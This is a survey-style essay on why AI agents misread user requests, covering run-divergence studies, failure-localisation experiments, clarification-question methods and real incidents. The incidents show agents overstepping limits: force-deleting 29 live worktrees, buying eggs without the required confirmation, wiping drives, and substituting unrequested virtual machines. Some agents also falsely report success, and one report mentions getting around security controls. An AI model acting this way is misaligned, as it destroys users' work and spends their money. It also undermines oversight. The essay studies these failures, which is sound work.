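Even when a misreading changes which tools the agent calls, it may not change the first one. For example, the shoe shop's agent has to find the order whether the shopper wants an exchange or a return. In more than half of Lee's mixed pairs, all three runs began with the same tool, although some of those runs later failed. So identical first calls don't show that the agent read the request the same way each time.

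*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two of 60,000 repeated coding runs. In both, Qwen3-32B tried to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. The first run then continued "Let me search" and used a command-line tool to search a single file. The second continued "Let me check" and used the same tool to search a whole folder. The first run later put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Lee's measure would treat the two opening calls as the same.

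The model had understood the task in both runs, so the early difference was not a misreading. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Most of those first differences are presumably harmless changes in wording.

On websites, agents often act on the wrong target. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compared successful and failed runs of the same web tasks and located the last point they had in common. For most agents, the most common first step on a wrong branch after that point was opening the wrong item's page. This made up 33 to 79% of such steps, depending on the agent. Some of these steps were probably sensible guesses, because many of the tasks included lookalike products that the agent could tell apart only by opening their pages. The successful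 and failed runs may both have used the same kind of action, so a list of action names would often miss the difference.

### Consistent tool sequences and success

Lee measured how closely each run followed the tools that other models used successfully, while Abel Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measures how similar a model's runs are to one another. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

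The first measure compares the order of tool names in two runs. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence:

sequence similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sequence

Turning the three-call exchange into the five-call return and purchase takes three edits, so their similarity is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The second measure, argument consistency, is the share of argument names and values that two runs have in common, compared step by step. Yagubyan averages both measures over every pair of runs.

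Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Both were lower for the vague tasks, at 0.79 and 0.52 respectively. Yagubyan also split the combinations of model and task at a sequence similarity of 0.90. The more consistent group was correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent group.

This comparison spans different tasks and models, so easy tasks could produce both consistent sequences and correct results. Lee's design avoids that problem. Part of the link between consistency and correctness also comes from the scoring, which counts a run as correct only if it uses the tools the task requires. A run that leaves out a required tool therefore differs from the others and is automatically scored as wrong.

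Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is weak evidence for early errors, because a difference is not necessarily an error and most of the tasks need only one to five calls, so two steps may be most of the run.

The vague tasks are a weak test of whether agents misread requests. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, any call to the calendar tool counts as a pass, so an agent that only lists the meetings could pass even if the user wanted a briefing on each one.

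The order of calls may vary more between runs when tasks are longer. Princeton's study of agent reliability found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary more in the order they take them. Yagubyan's similarity scores may be high partly because tasks with only two or three calls leave little to reorder.

### Early errors and gradual drift

Lee dates the point where an agent's tools began to differ from those of successful runs, while annotators in the studies of failed runs date the point where the agent first believed or did something wrong. A wrong belief can come many steps before the agent uses an unusual tool, so Lee's results need not conflict with those studies, where Zhao and colleagues put half of the decisive errors at or before step 7 and Wang and colleagues put the median origin 18% of the way through.

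Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, come closest to settling the question. They took 47 failed runs by the open model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, restored the agent's working environment as it was after a chosen step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of

*V*(*h*ₜ) = P(success | everything up to step *t*)

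In a failed run, this value starts at the agent's normal success rate for the task and ends at zero. A sharp fall shows where the agent lost its chance of success. Each run needed about 331 continuations.

The results support parts of both accounts. In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss, while in the other 30 the loss was more spread out. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through, usually when the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug. In one run, the agent read the relevant part of the plotting library Matplotlib at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided the fault was elsewhere and ran a harmless search for the other code, and none of the 32 continuations from that step succeeded.

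Only 4 of the 47 runs had their largest drop in the first five steps. This suggests that an early error in these coding tasks was usually a wrong conclusion reached after some investigation, not a misreading of the request at the start. But Shen and colleagues chose failed runs only from tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so their study, like Lee's, leaves out requests that an agent misreads every time.

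The study also gives a reason to doubt labels for the "first mistake". Four LLM judges read the failed runs and marked the step where each run first went wrong. At 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success did not fall. The researchers also tested 10 steps that a human annotator had marked in some of the runs, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them. Zhao's labels came from a different procedure, so these rates may not apply to them. Shen's method is also imprecise about single steps. In simulations based on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in the chance of success only 28% of the time.

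Shen and colleagues tested restarts directly. For each of 30 failed runs, they chose a point where restarting looked better than continuing, then restarted the agent eight times with the remaining steps. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. This is better evidence for restarting than Lee's calculation, although finding those points took hundreds of extra runs that an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

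### An experiment that could decide between them

Lee proposes copying runs when they are 75% complete, letting one copy continue and steering the other back towards the usual tools. This would test whether drift causes failure, but not whether a misreading caused the drift. Testing that would require changing only the agent's interpretation of the request.

Researchers could start with requests that have a recorded intent and give a careful reader enough information to act. The set should include requests that the agent always fails. After each step, they would save the run and ask a copy of it what the user wants, so that the question doesn't affect the original run. The answers would show roughly when any misreading occurred, though a model's stated interpretation may not be the one guiding its calls.

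The researchers would then continue or restart the saved runs in different ways and compare the success rates.

| Change | If a misreading caused the failure | If later drift caused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the interpretation before the first call | Large gain | Little gain |
| Correct it halfway through | Smaller gain, or none after a call that the agent can't undo | Little gain |
| Restart with the same request | Gain only if the misreading varies between runs | Gain |
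| Steer the agent back to the usual tools halfway through | Little gain if it still has the wrong goal | Gain |

Each correction would need a control in which the agent receives a neutral message of similar length, because any interruption might prompt it to check its work. To detect a difference as large as Shen's (39% versus 26%), the researchers would need about 200 runs for each change, and more if runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

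Requests that always fail would be the most informative. If fresh runs of the shoe exchange kept failing, but adding the sentence "She wants to swap them, not return them" made most of them succeed, then the agent could do the job but was misreading the request each time.

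## Reports from agents in use

Most of the failed runs discussed so far come from tests, where no one had a real use for the result. When an agent misreads a real user, that person can sometimes explain what they meant. A convincing report of a misreading needs the user's words, the agent's tool calls and the user's own account of the intent, but few published reports include all three.

### One stale folder and 29 live ones

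*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) gives the most complete account. Gaubert, a developer at the software company Mergify, had built up about 30 worktrees while using Claude Code. Worktrees are separate working folders that let a developer keep several branches of a project open at once.

Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, still listed one worktree whose folder no longer existed. Gaubert asked, "Can you remove the worktree .claude/worktrees/gifted-babbage please?" The agent removed it with the `--force` option. It then mentioned the other worktrees and asked, "Want me to clean up and remove the ones you don't need anymore?" Gaubert replied, "Yeah go ahead."

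Gaubert expected the agent to work out which worktrees were stale and perhaps show him a list. Instead, it wrote a loop that removed all 29 worktrees with `--force`. The branches and their commits survived, but he permanently lost all his uncommitted work.

The agent got the scope of the request wrong. It had offered to remove the worktrees Gaubert no longer needed, and he replied "go ahead", but the loop did nothing to identify which ones those were. Gaubert partly blames himself, writing that the agent took his words literally and that he hadn't meant what he said. This is too generous to the agent, because even on a literal reading of his reply, it did more than it had offered.

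Gaubert could still have stopped the deletion at the approval prompt, where Claude Code displays a command before running it. But he had got used to approving commands without reading them because the agent had been reliable for weeks. Anthropic reports that users in general accept 93% of the tool's permission prompts.

The `--force` option also kept the agent from seeing evidence that some of the folders were in use. Git normally refuses to delete a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, but with `--force` it deletes active and abandoned folders alike. The first removal had needed the option, and Gaubert thinks the agent kept using it in the loop without reconsidering.

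### Old branches and the wrong job

The cases from Anthropic's internal incident log are much shorter. In one, mentioned earlier, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete them. If the user meant only local branches, this agent also misread the scope of the request.

The agent already had a list when it wrote the pattern, so it could easily have shown the user the list before deleting anything. Anthropic describes the deletion as irreversible, although a colleague with a recent copy of a deleted branch can usually restore it.

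In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. It had understood the action but was guessing at the target, which might have belonged to someone else. It needed to ask before deleting anything, because cancelling a job can lose hours of unsaved computation. Clusters usually record who started each job, so the agent could probably have used the word "my" to limit the search to the user's own jobs.

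Anthropic adapted both examples to illustrate what its permission system blocks, and it reports only what the users might have meant. The examples are good evidence that agents act on guesses about scope and target, but unlike Gaubert's account, they don't establish that the guesses were wrong.

### A price check that became a purchase

An agent can also mistake a request for information for an instruction to act. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged in to grocery sites, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards.

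Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the minimum order was $20. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart and bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 while he was away from his computer. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

The simplest explanation is that Operator misread Fowler's request as an instruction to buy the eggs. But Fowler had also just mentioned checking the final price, which many shopping sites show only at checkout. The agent may have gone there to find the total and then placed the order by mistake. Fowler could reconstruct only some of its actions, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

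OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that Operator had placed the order without asking.

### Misreading or overreach

Anthropic labels the branch deletion both a misinterpreted instruction and an overeager act. These labels seem to conflict, because an overeager agent is supposed to have understood the goal. They are compatible if the goal was to tidy up branches in general, but if it was to tidy up the user's local branches, the agent did not understand it.

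Anthropic's category of honest mistakes covers agents that are wrong about a resource, such as one that believes a shared branch is its own, so it doesn't resolve this. A misread request has no obvious place in Anthropic's categories. That hardly matters for Anthropic's purposes, since it wants its action classifier to block the deletion whatever the cause, but it matters more to someone deciding whether a clearer request would have prevented the problem.

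Telling a misreading from overreach would first require asking the user whether they wanted the remote branches deleted. If they didn't, the next step would be to check what the agent wrote before the deletion. Writing that the user wanted old branches removed from the server would suggest a misreading, while writing that the local branches were done and the server could use a tidy as well would suggest overreach.

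Because such notes can mislead, researchers should also rerun the task with the request changed to "clean up the old branches on my laptop". An agent that misread the scope should now leave the server alone, while an overeager one might still go on to clean up the server. Adding "don't touch the server" would be a worse test because both agents would probably obey.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a safety report on that family of models, also attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mostly to a mix of overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively. In one case from the company's internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It then stopped programs running on them and force-removed worktrees, possibly destroying uncommitted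 work.

The published account is a monitoring system's summary and doesn't quote the user, but the agent evidently looked for the right names, so it had probably read the request correctly. It went wrong when the search failed and it picked substitutes instead of stopping to ask, so a clearer request would probably not have helped.

### Understood requests and badly written commands

Some apparent misreadings are errors in writing a command. In early 2026, a developer asked Codex to delete some temporary Python files and lost everything on the drive. Notebookcheck explained that the problem was punctuation, though Itdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* attributed the loss to Codex misinterpreting the command.

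The script put a backslash before the quotation marks inside a command, but PowerShell, the Windows program running the script, requires a different character there. The older Windows command line read the stray backslash as the top folder of the drive and deleted everything in it. According to Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026), the command ran without a confirmation prompt.

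Two users of Cursor, a coding tool, described similar losses in more detail on the company's forum. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, from June 2026, the user asked an agent to move a project folder to another drive. The agent moved it and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty original. It labelled the command "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", so it meant to delete only one folder, but the command wiped about 200 GB from the user's main drive.

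The following month, according to *rmdir /s with trailing \ before " escapes target and wipes volume root*, an agent tried to delete one temporary folder and set off about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. The agent concluded that the cleanup had failed, even though the error output listed folders from elsewhere on the drive. Cursor staff confirmed in both threads that quotation marks in such commands can make them delete the wrong location.

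The cause of an agent's error may be impossible to find without a record of the command at each stage. In November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity erased a user's D: drive. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. In The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the agent explains that it was trying to clear the project's cache and targeted the wrong folder.

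Neither report includes the request that led to the deletion, and neither establishes whether the model wrote that path itself or a quoting error truncated a longer one. The agent's explanation doesn't settle this, because a model asked about an earlier action may give a plausible but false account.

### Commands that change on the way

A correctly written command can change before it runs, because it passes through several pieces of software that may each interpret its quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks again. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`.

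Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens in real work. They collected 47,828 shell calls (text commands to the operating system) that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows. The calls came from 261 sessions by six developers at one company over 11 weeks.

Rerunning old commands could do damage, so the researchers sent them along the same route to harmless software that only reported what it received. They counted a call as changed only if the receiving program would interpret it differently, since two commands written differently can mean the same thing.

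Among the calls, 11,982 had features that can cause trouble in transit, such as backslashes, certain quotation marks or very long text. Of these, 1,199 changed, which is 10% of the calls at risk and about 2.5% of all calls. For Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, 12% of the 7,491 calls at risk changed. Most of these changes merged pairs of backslashes. In 535 of the 663 such calls that ran (80.7%), the wrong action went ahead without any reported error.

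The problem depends heavily on the software that launches the command. On Linux, none of the 4,012 calls from nine developers or the 161,214 calls from outside developers changed, because the agents passed each command directly to its shell. The Windows figures come from a single company, so other users may see quite different rates.

When a changed call did produce an error, the message usually misled the agent about the cause. The Windows sessions contained 426 Bash or Python parse errors, which normally mean that someone has written invalid code. In 306 of them, the model had written valid code and the software had changed it before it was parsed. The agent got 162 of these calls to work by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and never retried the other 114.

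These failures are easy to mistake for misreadings because the log contains only what the model wrote and what came back. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, the logs of 102 failures and asked it to find the cause of each, using a method from Zhang's study of failed runs. It attributed 97 to the agent's model, while human annotators attributed 56 to the software between the model and the program it called. A better judge would still have no record of what the program had received.

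In one test, researchers had 13 models commit a change three times each, with a message containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the researchers deliberately used a launch method known to alter such text, and only one of the 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success. A user who found the wrong message in the project's history could easily conclude that the agent had misread the request.

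| Case | Request | Command the model wrote | Command that arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mergify worktrees | Misread | Removed every worktree | No sign of a change |
| Codex drive deletion | Apparently understood | Wrong punctuation for PowerShell | Pointed to the whole drive |
| Commit-message test | Understood | Correct | Usually altered |

Yang and colleagues would count a command like the Codex one as the model's error, because it was already wrong for PowerShell when the model wrote it. They compare what ran with the call the model wrote, not with what the user wanted, so the shoe shop's mistaken refund would pass their test.

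A changed call can also look like an error at the start of a run. In another of their tests, agents had to pass the result of each tool call to the next. With the same launch method, 524 runs contained a changed call, and in 483 of them it was the first call. Someone looking for the earliest error in those 483 runs would mark the first call, which is also where a misread request might first show up.

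To check that the changes caused the failures, the researchers repaired the route and replayed the agents' recorded actions unchanged. Of the 173 failures that contained a changed call, 137 became successes, compared with none of the 187 failures that had no changed call.

This probably explains few of the early errors that Zhao and colleagues found in coding runs on Terminal-Bench. Yang's team examined 4,356 scored attempts on a newer version of that test, made with two agent programs that type commands into a terminal, and found altered commands in 137 of them (about 3%).

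### From cases to rates

Case reports show that agents misread real users and how one misreading leads to a destructive call. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar requests went well. They also overrepresent dramatic errors, because a user whose agent does too little can usually ask again and is less likely to write about it. The agents in the cases above deleted or bought things, whereas those in the experiment with indirect and formal requests mostly did too little.

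METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases, but it covers agents that knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, so it excludes innocent misreadings. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports on its models, which may reflect the amount Anthropic publishes as much as its agents' behavior. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

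In its own internal traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although the absolute rate was low. These actions include deliberately getting around security controls, so their rate doesn't measure how often the models misread requests.

Tang and colleagues come closer to one because they started with ordinary coding sessions instead of known failures. But their method relies on developers' objections, so it would miss a misreading that the developer never noticed or fixed by hand without comment. Fowler learned about his eggs from a phone alert before Operator told him they had cost $19.68. To count the misreadings that users miss, researchers would have to choose sessions at random and ask each user what they had wanted before showing them what the agent did.

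## Tests of asking before acting

The shoe shop's agent could have avoided its mistake by asking, "Do you want to swap these for a 9, or return them and buy a new pair?" Researchers have found several ways to make agents ask more questions, but it is harder to make them ask only when the answer matters.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misread the request, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and *C* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

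*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong and answering a question takes the user 2 minutes. The agent should ask if acting on a wrong reading would waste more than 20 minutes, because the expected loss would then be more than 2 minutes. For example, it should ask when a wrong reading would waste 50 minutes, since the expected loss is 5 minutes, but act when it would waste only 5 minutes, since the expected loss is half a minute.

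This assumes that the answer always clears up the misreading. If it does so only half the time, asking saves 2.5 minutes in the 50-minute case, barely enough to make up for the time spent asking. The rule also leaves out a third option, starting with a harmless step such as looking up the price of a size 9.

The weak point is that the agent usually has to estimate *p*. When 50 minutes are at stake, the agent should ask if *p* is above 4%. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time but estimates 2% will expect to lose one minute by not asking, when the average loss is five. It therefore won't ask the question that could have corrected its misreading. The problem is worst for wording that misleads a model almost every time.

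Developers can partly avoid this by using measured error rates for each type of action instead of the agent's own confidence. They can also require the agent to ask whenever the possible loss is large. If a mistake would waste eight hours of someone's work, a two-minute question is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.4%.

### Prompting agents to ask

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced NoisyToolBench, an early test of asking before acting, in *Learning to Ask*. They gave ten volunteers descriptions of 100 tools and had each volunteer write one instruction per tool, for 1,000 in all. They then sorted the flawed instructions into four kinds.

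| Flaw | Share of flawed instructions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | 56.0% | Setting an alarm without giving a time |
| Wrong details | 17.3% | Logging in with a mistyped password |
| Beyond the tools | 15.3% | Requesting something no available tool can do |
| Several possible meanings | 11.3% | Asking who directed *The Matrix* when several versions exist |

The volunteers were writing for tools they had been handed, so people with errands of their own may make different mistakes.

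For the test, the researchers introduced these flaws by hand into 200 clear requests. They also wrote the question an agent should ask and the user's answer. Their Ask-when-Needed prompt has the model check the request before each tool call, ask about anything missing or wrong, and tell the user if the tools can't do the job.

The table shows how the prompt changed GPT-4o's results.

| Flaw | Asked the expected question | Made the correct calls | Gave the correct final answer |
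| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Several possible meanings | 18% → 80% | 28% → 46% | 16% → 30% |
| Wrong details | 12% → 60% | 12% → 44% | 10% → 32% |

For every 100 requests with missing information, GPT-4o asked 38 more good questions but gave only two more correct answers. Other models made better use of the replies. OpenAI's o3-mini never asked for missing information without the prompt but asked 78% of the time with it, and its correct answers rose from 16% to 52%.

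GPT-4o also asked about one unnecessary question for every two requests with these flaws. That figure may be too high, because the scoring program counted any question that didn't resemble the expected one as unnecessary. Gemini 1.5 asked as many as nine unnecessary questions per request when combined with a method that tries out many sequences of calls.

On 200 clear requests, the prompt made little difference to the success rate, which fell from 54% to 51% for GPT-4o and rose from 60% to 64% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models asked needless questions on those requests. All the models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

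### Choosing questions by what they reveal

Later methods train a model to judge its questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for how much the answer reveals about the user's goal. (This is a different group from the one behind *Defa*.) During training, the researchers know the goal and have it written out in full. A model calculates how probable that text is, token by token, before and after the question and answer join the conversation:

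reward = average log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log *P*(goal | conversation)

Asking nothing earns zero, so a question has to tell the model something to be worthwhile.

In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black size 6 sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. The average log probability of her goal starts at −3.26. If the model asks how she wants to pay, her answer supplies the gift card number and the average rises to −2.62. The reward is 0.65, which means each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average. If the model instead asks her to confirm the size and colour she has already given, the average falls to −3.32 and the reward is −0.05.

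The researchers used this reward to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a separate clarifier. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user a question or stays silent. They tested it with five agents on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, in which a simulated user starts with a vague request.

Average success rose from 23.6% to a reported 27.3%, although the five agents' individual scores average 27.0%. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in retail. With only 50 airline tasks, that is fewer than three extra successes per agent on average. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier several times its size asked 2.6, and success fell slightly, from 23.6% to 23.0%.

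In a further comparison, the simulated user explained everything in the first message, which shows how much a perfect clarifier could have achieved. An agent running on Qwen3-8B then succeeded on 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when the request was vague and 17.8% when the clarifier could ask about it. The clarifier therefore recovered 2.4 of the 2.6 percentage points lost to vagueness. That loss was small, and the agent failed 82% of the tasks even when the user had left nothing out.

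The clarifier also asks too late to prevent some mistakes, because it waits for a tool call. In one run, a user wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, which could have meant the price of the upgrade or the total fare. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which one the user meant. The purchase turned out to be within budget.

Deng and colleagues give no rate of needless questions on clear requests, since every request in their main test begins vague.

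### Asking only when the answer would help

An answer can reveal a lot about a user without helping the agent. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would be informative but useless for this choice, while asking when they need to arrive could determine which flight to pick.

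They illustrate this with a small example. The agent has to guess a coin toss, and the user's goal also includes a number from 1 to *K* that has no effect on the score. Whenever *K* is above 2, learning the number provides more information than learning the toss (log *K* versus log 2). But it leaves the agent's chance of success at 50%, while learning the toss raises it to 100%.

Their method therefore estimates how much a question would improve the result:

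value of asking about *z* = expected score if the agent asks about *z* first − expected score if it carries on

If the shoe shop's agent would succeed 60% of the time by carrying on and 85% of the time after asking about an exchange, the value of the question is 25 percentage points. That value depends on the agent as well as the request, because asking doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer, and telling it to ask doesn't help if it would have asked anyway.

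To estimate the value of asking a question, the researchers pause a training run and continue it several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. Usually two copies carry on, two ask about the most promising topic, and one asks about something else. The researchers use the differences in score to train a small network, the controller, to predict the value of a question. The same runs also train the agent. As the agent improves, the value of a question changes, so the controller needs new labels. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. Once no question meets that condition, the agent handles the rest of the run without the controller and may still ask questions of its own.

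With Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score on all ten kinds of task tested. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, its success rate rose from 20.9% to 32.5% in retail tasks and from 23.8% to 35.0% in airline tasks. The best competing methods reached 30.0% and 33.3%, so the lead is small and could be partly luck.

The largest gain was in a travel-planning test, from 26.7% to 63.7%, with the best competitor at 50.5%. But an agent can score points on that test just for drawing out the user's preferences, as well as for good recommendations. When the researchers removed the controller after training, the agent still scored 59.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore in the agent itself, and the controller's decisions about when to ask added about four points.

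Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with the information-gain reward. Its travel score rose to 43.8%, but its retail score fell to 18.0%, below the untrained model's. This setup differs from the original, where a separate clarifier asked the questions, but the result suggests that the reward doesn't help everywhere.

The researchers don't report how many questions their agent asked, but their results on IN3, a test that mixes vague and clear instructions, put a lower limit on how often it asked needlessly. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Its accuracy on the clear ones must have been lower than 83.95%, so it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them.

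Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking a question, *C*, only when the test specifies one, and otherwise set *C* to zero. With *C* at zero, even a tiny predicted benefit justifies asking, which makes needless questions more likely.

In *Clarify Before Executing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that makes 3D models. Before running any of the slow software involved, the agent must choose between executing the request and asking about it. Its training reward is the quality of the result minus a penalty for every turn of conversation. The agent completed 60.40% of single-step tasks and 43.34% of multi-step ones, more than twice the success rates of the methods they compared it with. But every request in their test contains a flaw, so the test can't show whether the agent would also ask needless questions about requests without one.

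### Withholding tools until the goal is clear

*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) controls which tools the agent can see, rather than training a model to ask as the methods above do. The system describes every tool by what it requires and what it produces. An email tool, for instance, might require a finished draft and produce a sent message. Once it has the goal, the system can find the shortest sequence of tools that reaches it and show the model only the next one.

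That approach fails if the system has the wrong goal. Told to "take care of this email", it could follow a perfectly valid route to deleting a message that the user wanted to answer. GIST-CMTF therefore has the model list possible goals with a confidence score for each. In its simplest form, the system asks the user if

*p*₁ < τ or *p*₁ − *p*₂ < δ

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two highest scores and τ and δ are thresholds that the developer sets. If the model gave 45% to drafting a reply and 40% to archiving the message, a required margin of 10 points would trigger a question. Until the user answers, asking is the only action available to the model. The system can also take account of vague verbs, missing details and risky actions such as sending or deleting.

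The researchers tested it with seven models on 120 invented office tasks, 40 of which had a clearly stated goal. They compared it with two versions that always commit to a goal. One uses the model's top guess, and the other picks the goal whose description best matches the request.

| Method | Success, all tasks | Wrong goal, all tasks | Wrong goal, ambiguous tasks | Wrong goal, clear tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
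| Model's top guess | 80.1% | 19.4% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| Closest description | 82.9% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GIST-CMTF | 97.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Correct goal supplied | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GIST-CMTF asked a question in 66% of all runs, including 16.8% of the runs with a clear request.

GIST-CMTF greatly improves results on ambiguous requests, but filtering the tools caused part of the problem it fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 97.5% of the time when shown all 32 tools, 88.3% when made to commit to its top guess, and 100% with GIST-CMTF. The strongest model in the test therefore gained only 2.5 points over no filtering. Weaker models gained much more. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 29.2% with every tool visible to 98.3% with GIST-CMTF.

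The results also depend on how common ambiguous requests are. In this test, a third of the requests are ambiguous and a third are clear. On clear requests, choosing the closest description never led to the wrong goal, while GIST-CMTF did so 5% of the time. If all requests were of these two kinds, GIST-CMTF would make fewer wrong-goal errors than choosing the closest description only if more than about one in ten were ambiguous. Real requests probably match the goal descriptions less closely than the test's invented ones do, which would favour GIST-CMTF.

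The three main methods report different things, and they start from different baselines.

| Method | Task success | Questions | Needless questions on clear requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain (Deng and colleagues) | 23.6% → 27.3% | 1.2 per task | No figure |
| CLEAT (Huang and colleagues) | 20.9% → 32.5% in retail | No figure | More than 16%, calculated from IN3 |
| GIST-CMTF (Suresh Babu and Shukla) | 80.1% → 97.0% | In 66% of runs | 16.8% |

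### Questions and drafts taken as permission

An agent that mistakes a question for an instruction may see nothing to ask about.

Jia and colleagues built 67 scenarios in which a user asks if something is possible, or wants a comparison, a draft or a list of candidates, and the agent has a tool that would carry out the action itself. The agent passes if it provides the information or the draft and waits for explicit permission to act. The researchers ran each scenario twice per model, once with a message that the agent was trusted to work independently and once with a warning to stay within its authority.

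Llama 4 Maverick, one of the study's LLM judges, rated the agents' behavior unsafe in 42.8% of these runs on average. The rate was 85.8% for Doubao-Seed-1.6 and zero for GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The published figures don't separate questions from draft requests.

In these tests, a second LLM plays the user and pushes the agent to act, with deadlines, hints and complaints about having to confirm things, so the rates don't show how often an agent would make this mistake with an ordinary user. The pressure can amount to a new instruction, as with the old files in an earlier example, so some failures are better described as giving in than as misreading.

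Caution didn't generally make the agents less useful. Across the study's risk categories, models with fewer unsafe runs tended to make more progress on the user's task. More capable models may be better at both. In these scenarios, the safe response was also usually the useful one because it did what the user asked, such as writing a draft when the user wanted a draft.

### Restating the request and showing a plan

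An agent can also state what it is about to do and wait for approval. In the shoe shop example, it might say, "I'll refund $60 for your size 8 and order a size 9 for $85. Is that right?" The shopper would probably object. Unlike a question triggered by doubt, this check can catch a misreading even when the agent is confident, as long as the agent always shows its plan before doing anything consequential.

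There is little evidence on whether restating a request before acting helps. In Mehta's experiments with coding agents, stating an interpretation before editing barely changed success, but no user was there to read and correct it. In Olivia Lopez's exchange, confirming her size and colour earned a negative reward, which seems to count against restating, but the agent had understood her correctly. If it had read back a wrong plan, her correction would have been very informative.

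The information-gain reward also doesn't account for the possible loss. Confirming a correct plan reveals almost nothing, whether the next call looks up a price or spends $600. Under the rule at the start of this section, the price lookup doesn't need confirmation, but the purchase may well need it.

A plan helps only if it includes the detail the agent got wrong. The shopper could not have spotted the mistake from "I'll sort out your size 9". Gaubert would have had a much better chance of saving his 29 folders if the agent had listed them before he said "go ahead". The user also has to read the plan, and users approve most permission prompts.

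The agent must also wait for the answer. τ-bench's rules require the user's explicit confirmation before an upgrade like the one in Deng's example, but the agent went ahead without it. Software that blocks the purchase until the user replies would be more dependable than relying on the model to follow a rule.

None of these studies compares runs in which a user approves a plan with otherwise identical runs in which the agent asks a question or simply acts. Such a test would need to include requests that the agent confidently misreads, since a plan should have the greatest advantage there. It would also need to record how long users spend reading plans and how many wrong plans they approve.

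### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

The two developers' published guidance leaves most of these decisions to the model's judgement. In its Model Spec, updated in October 2026, OpenAI bases its models' behaviour on faithfulness to human intent. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, and it expects more capable models to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

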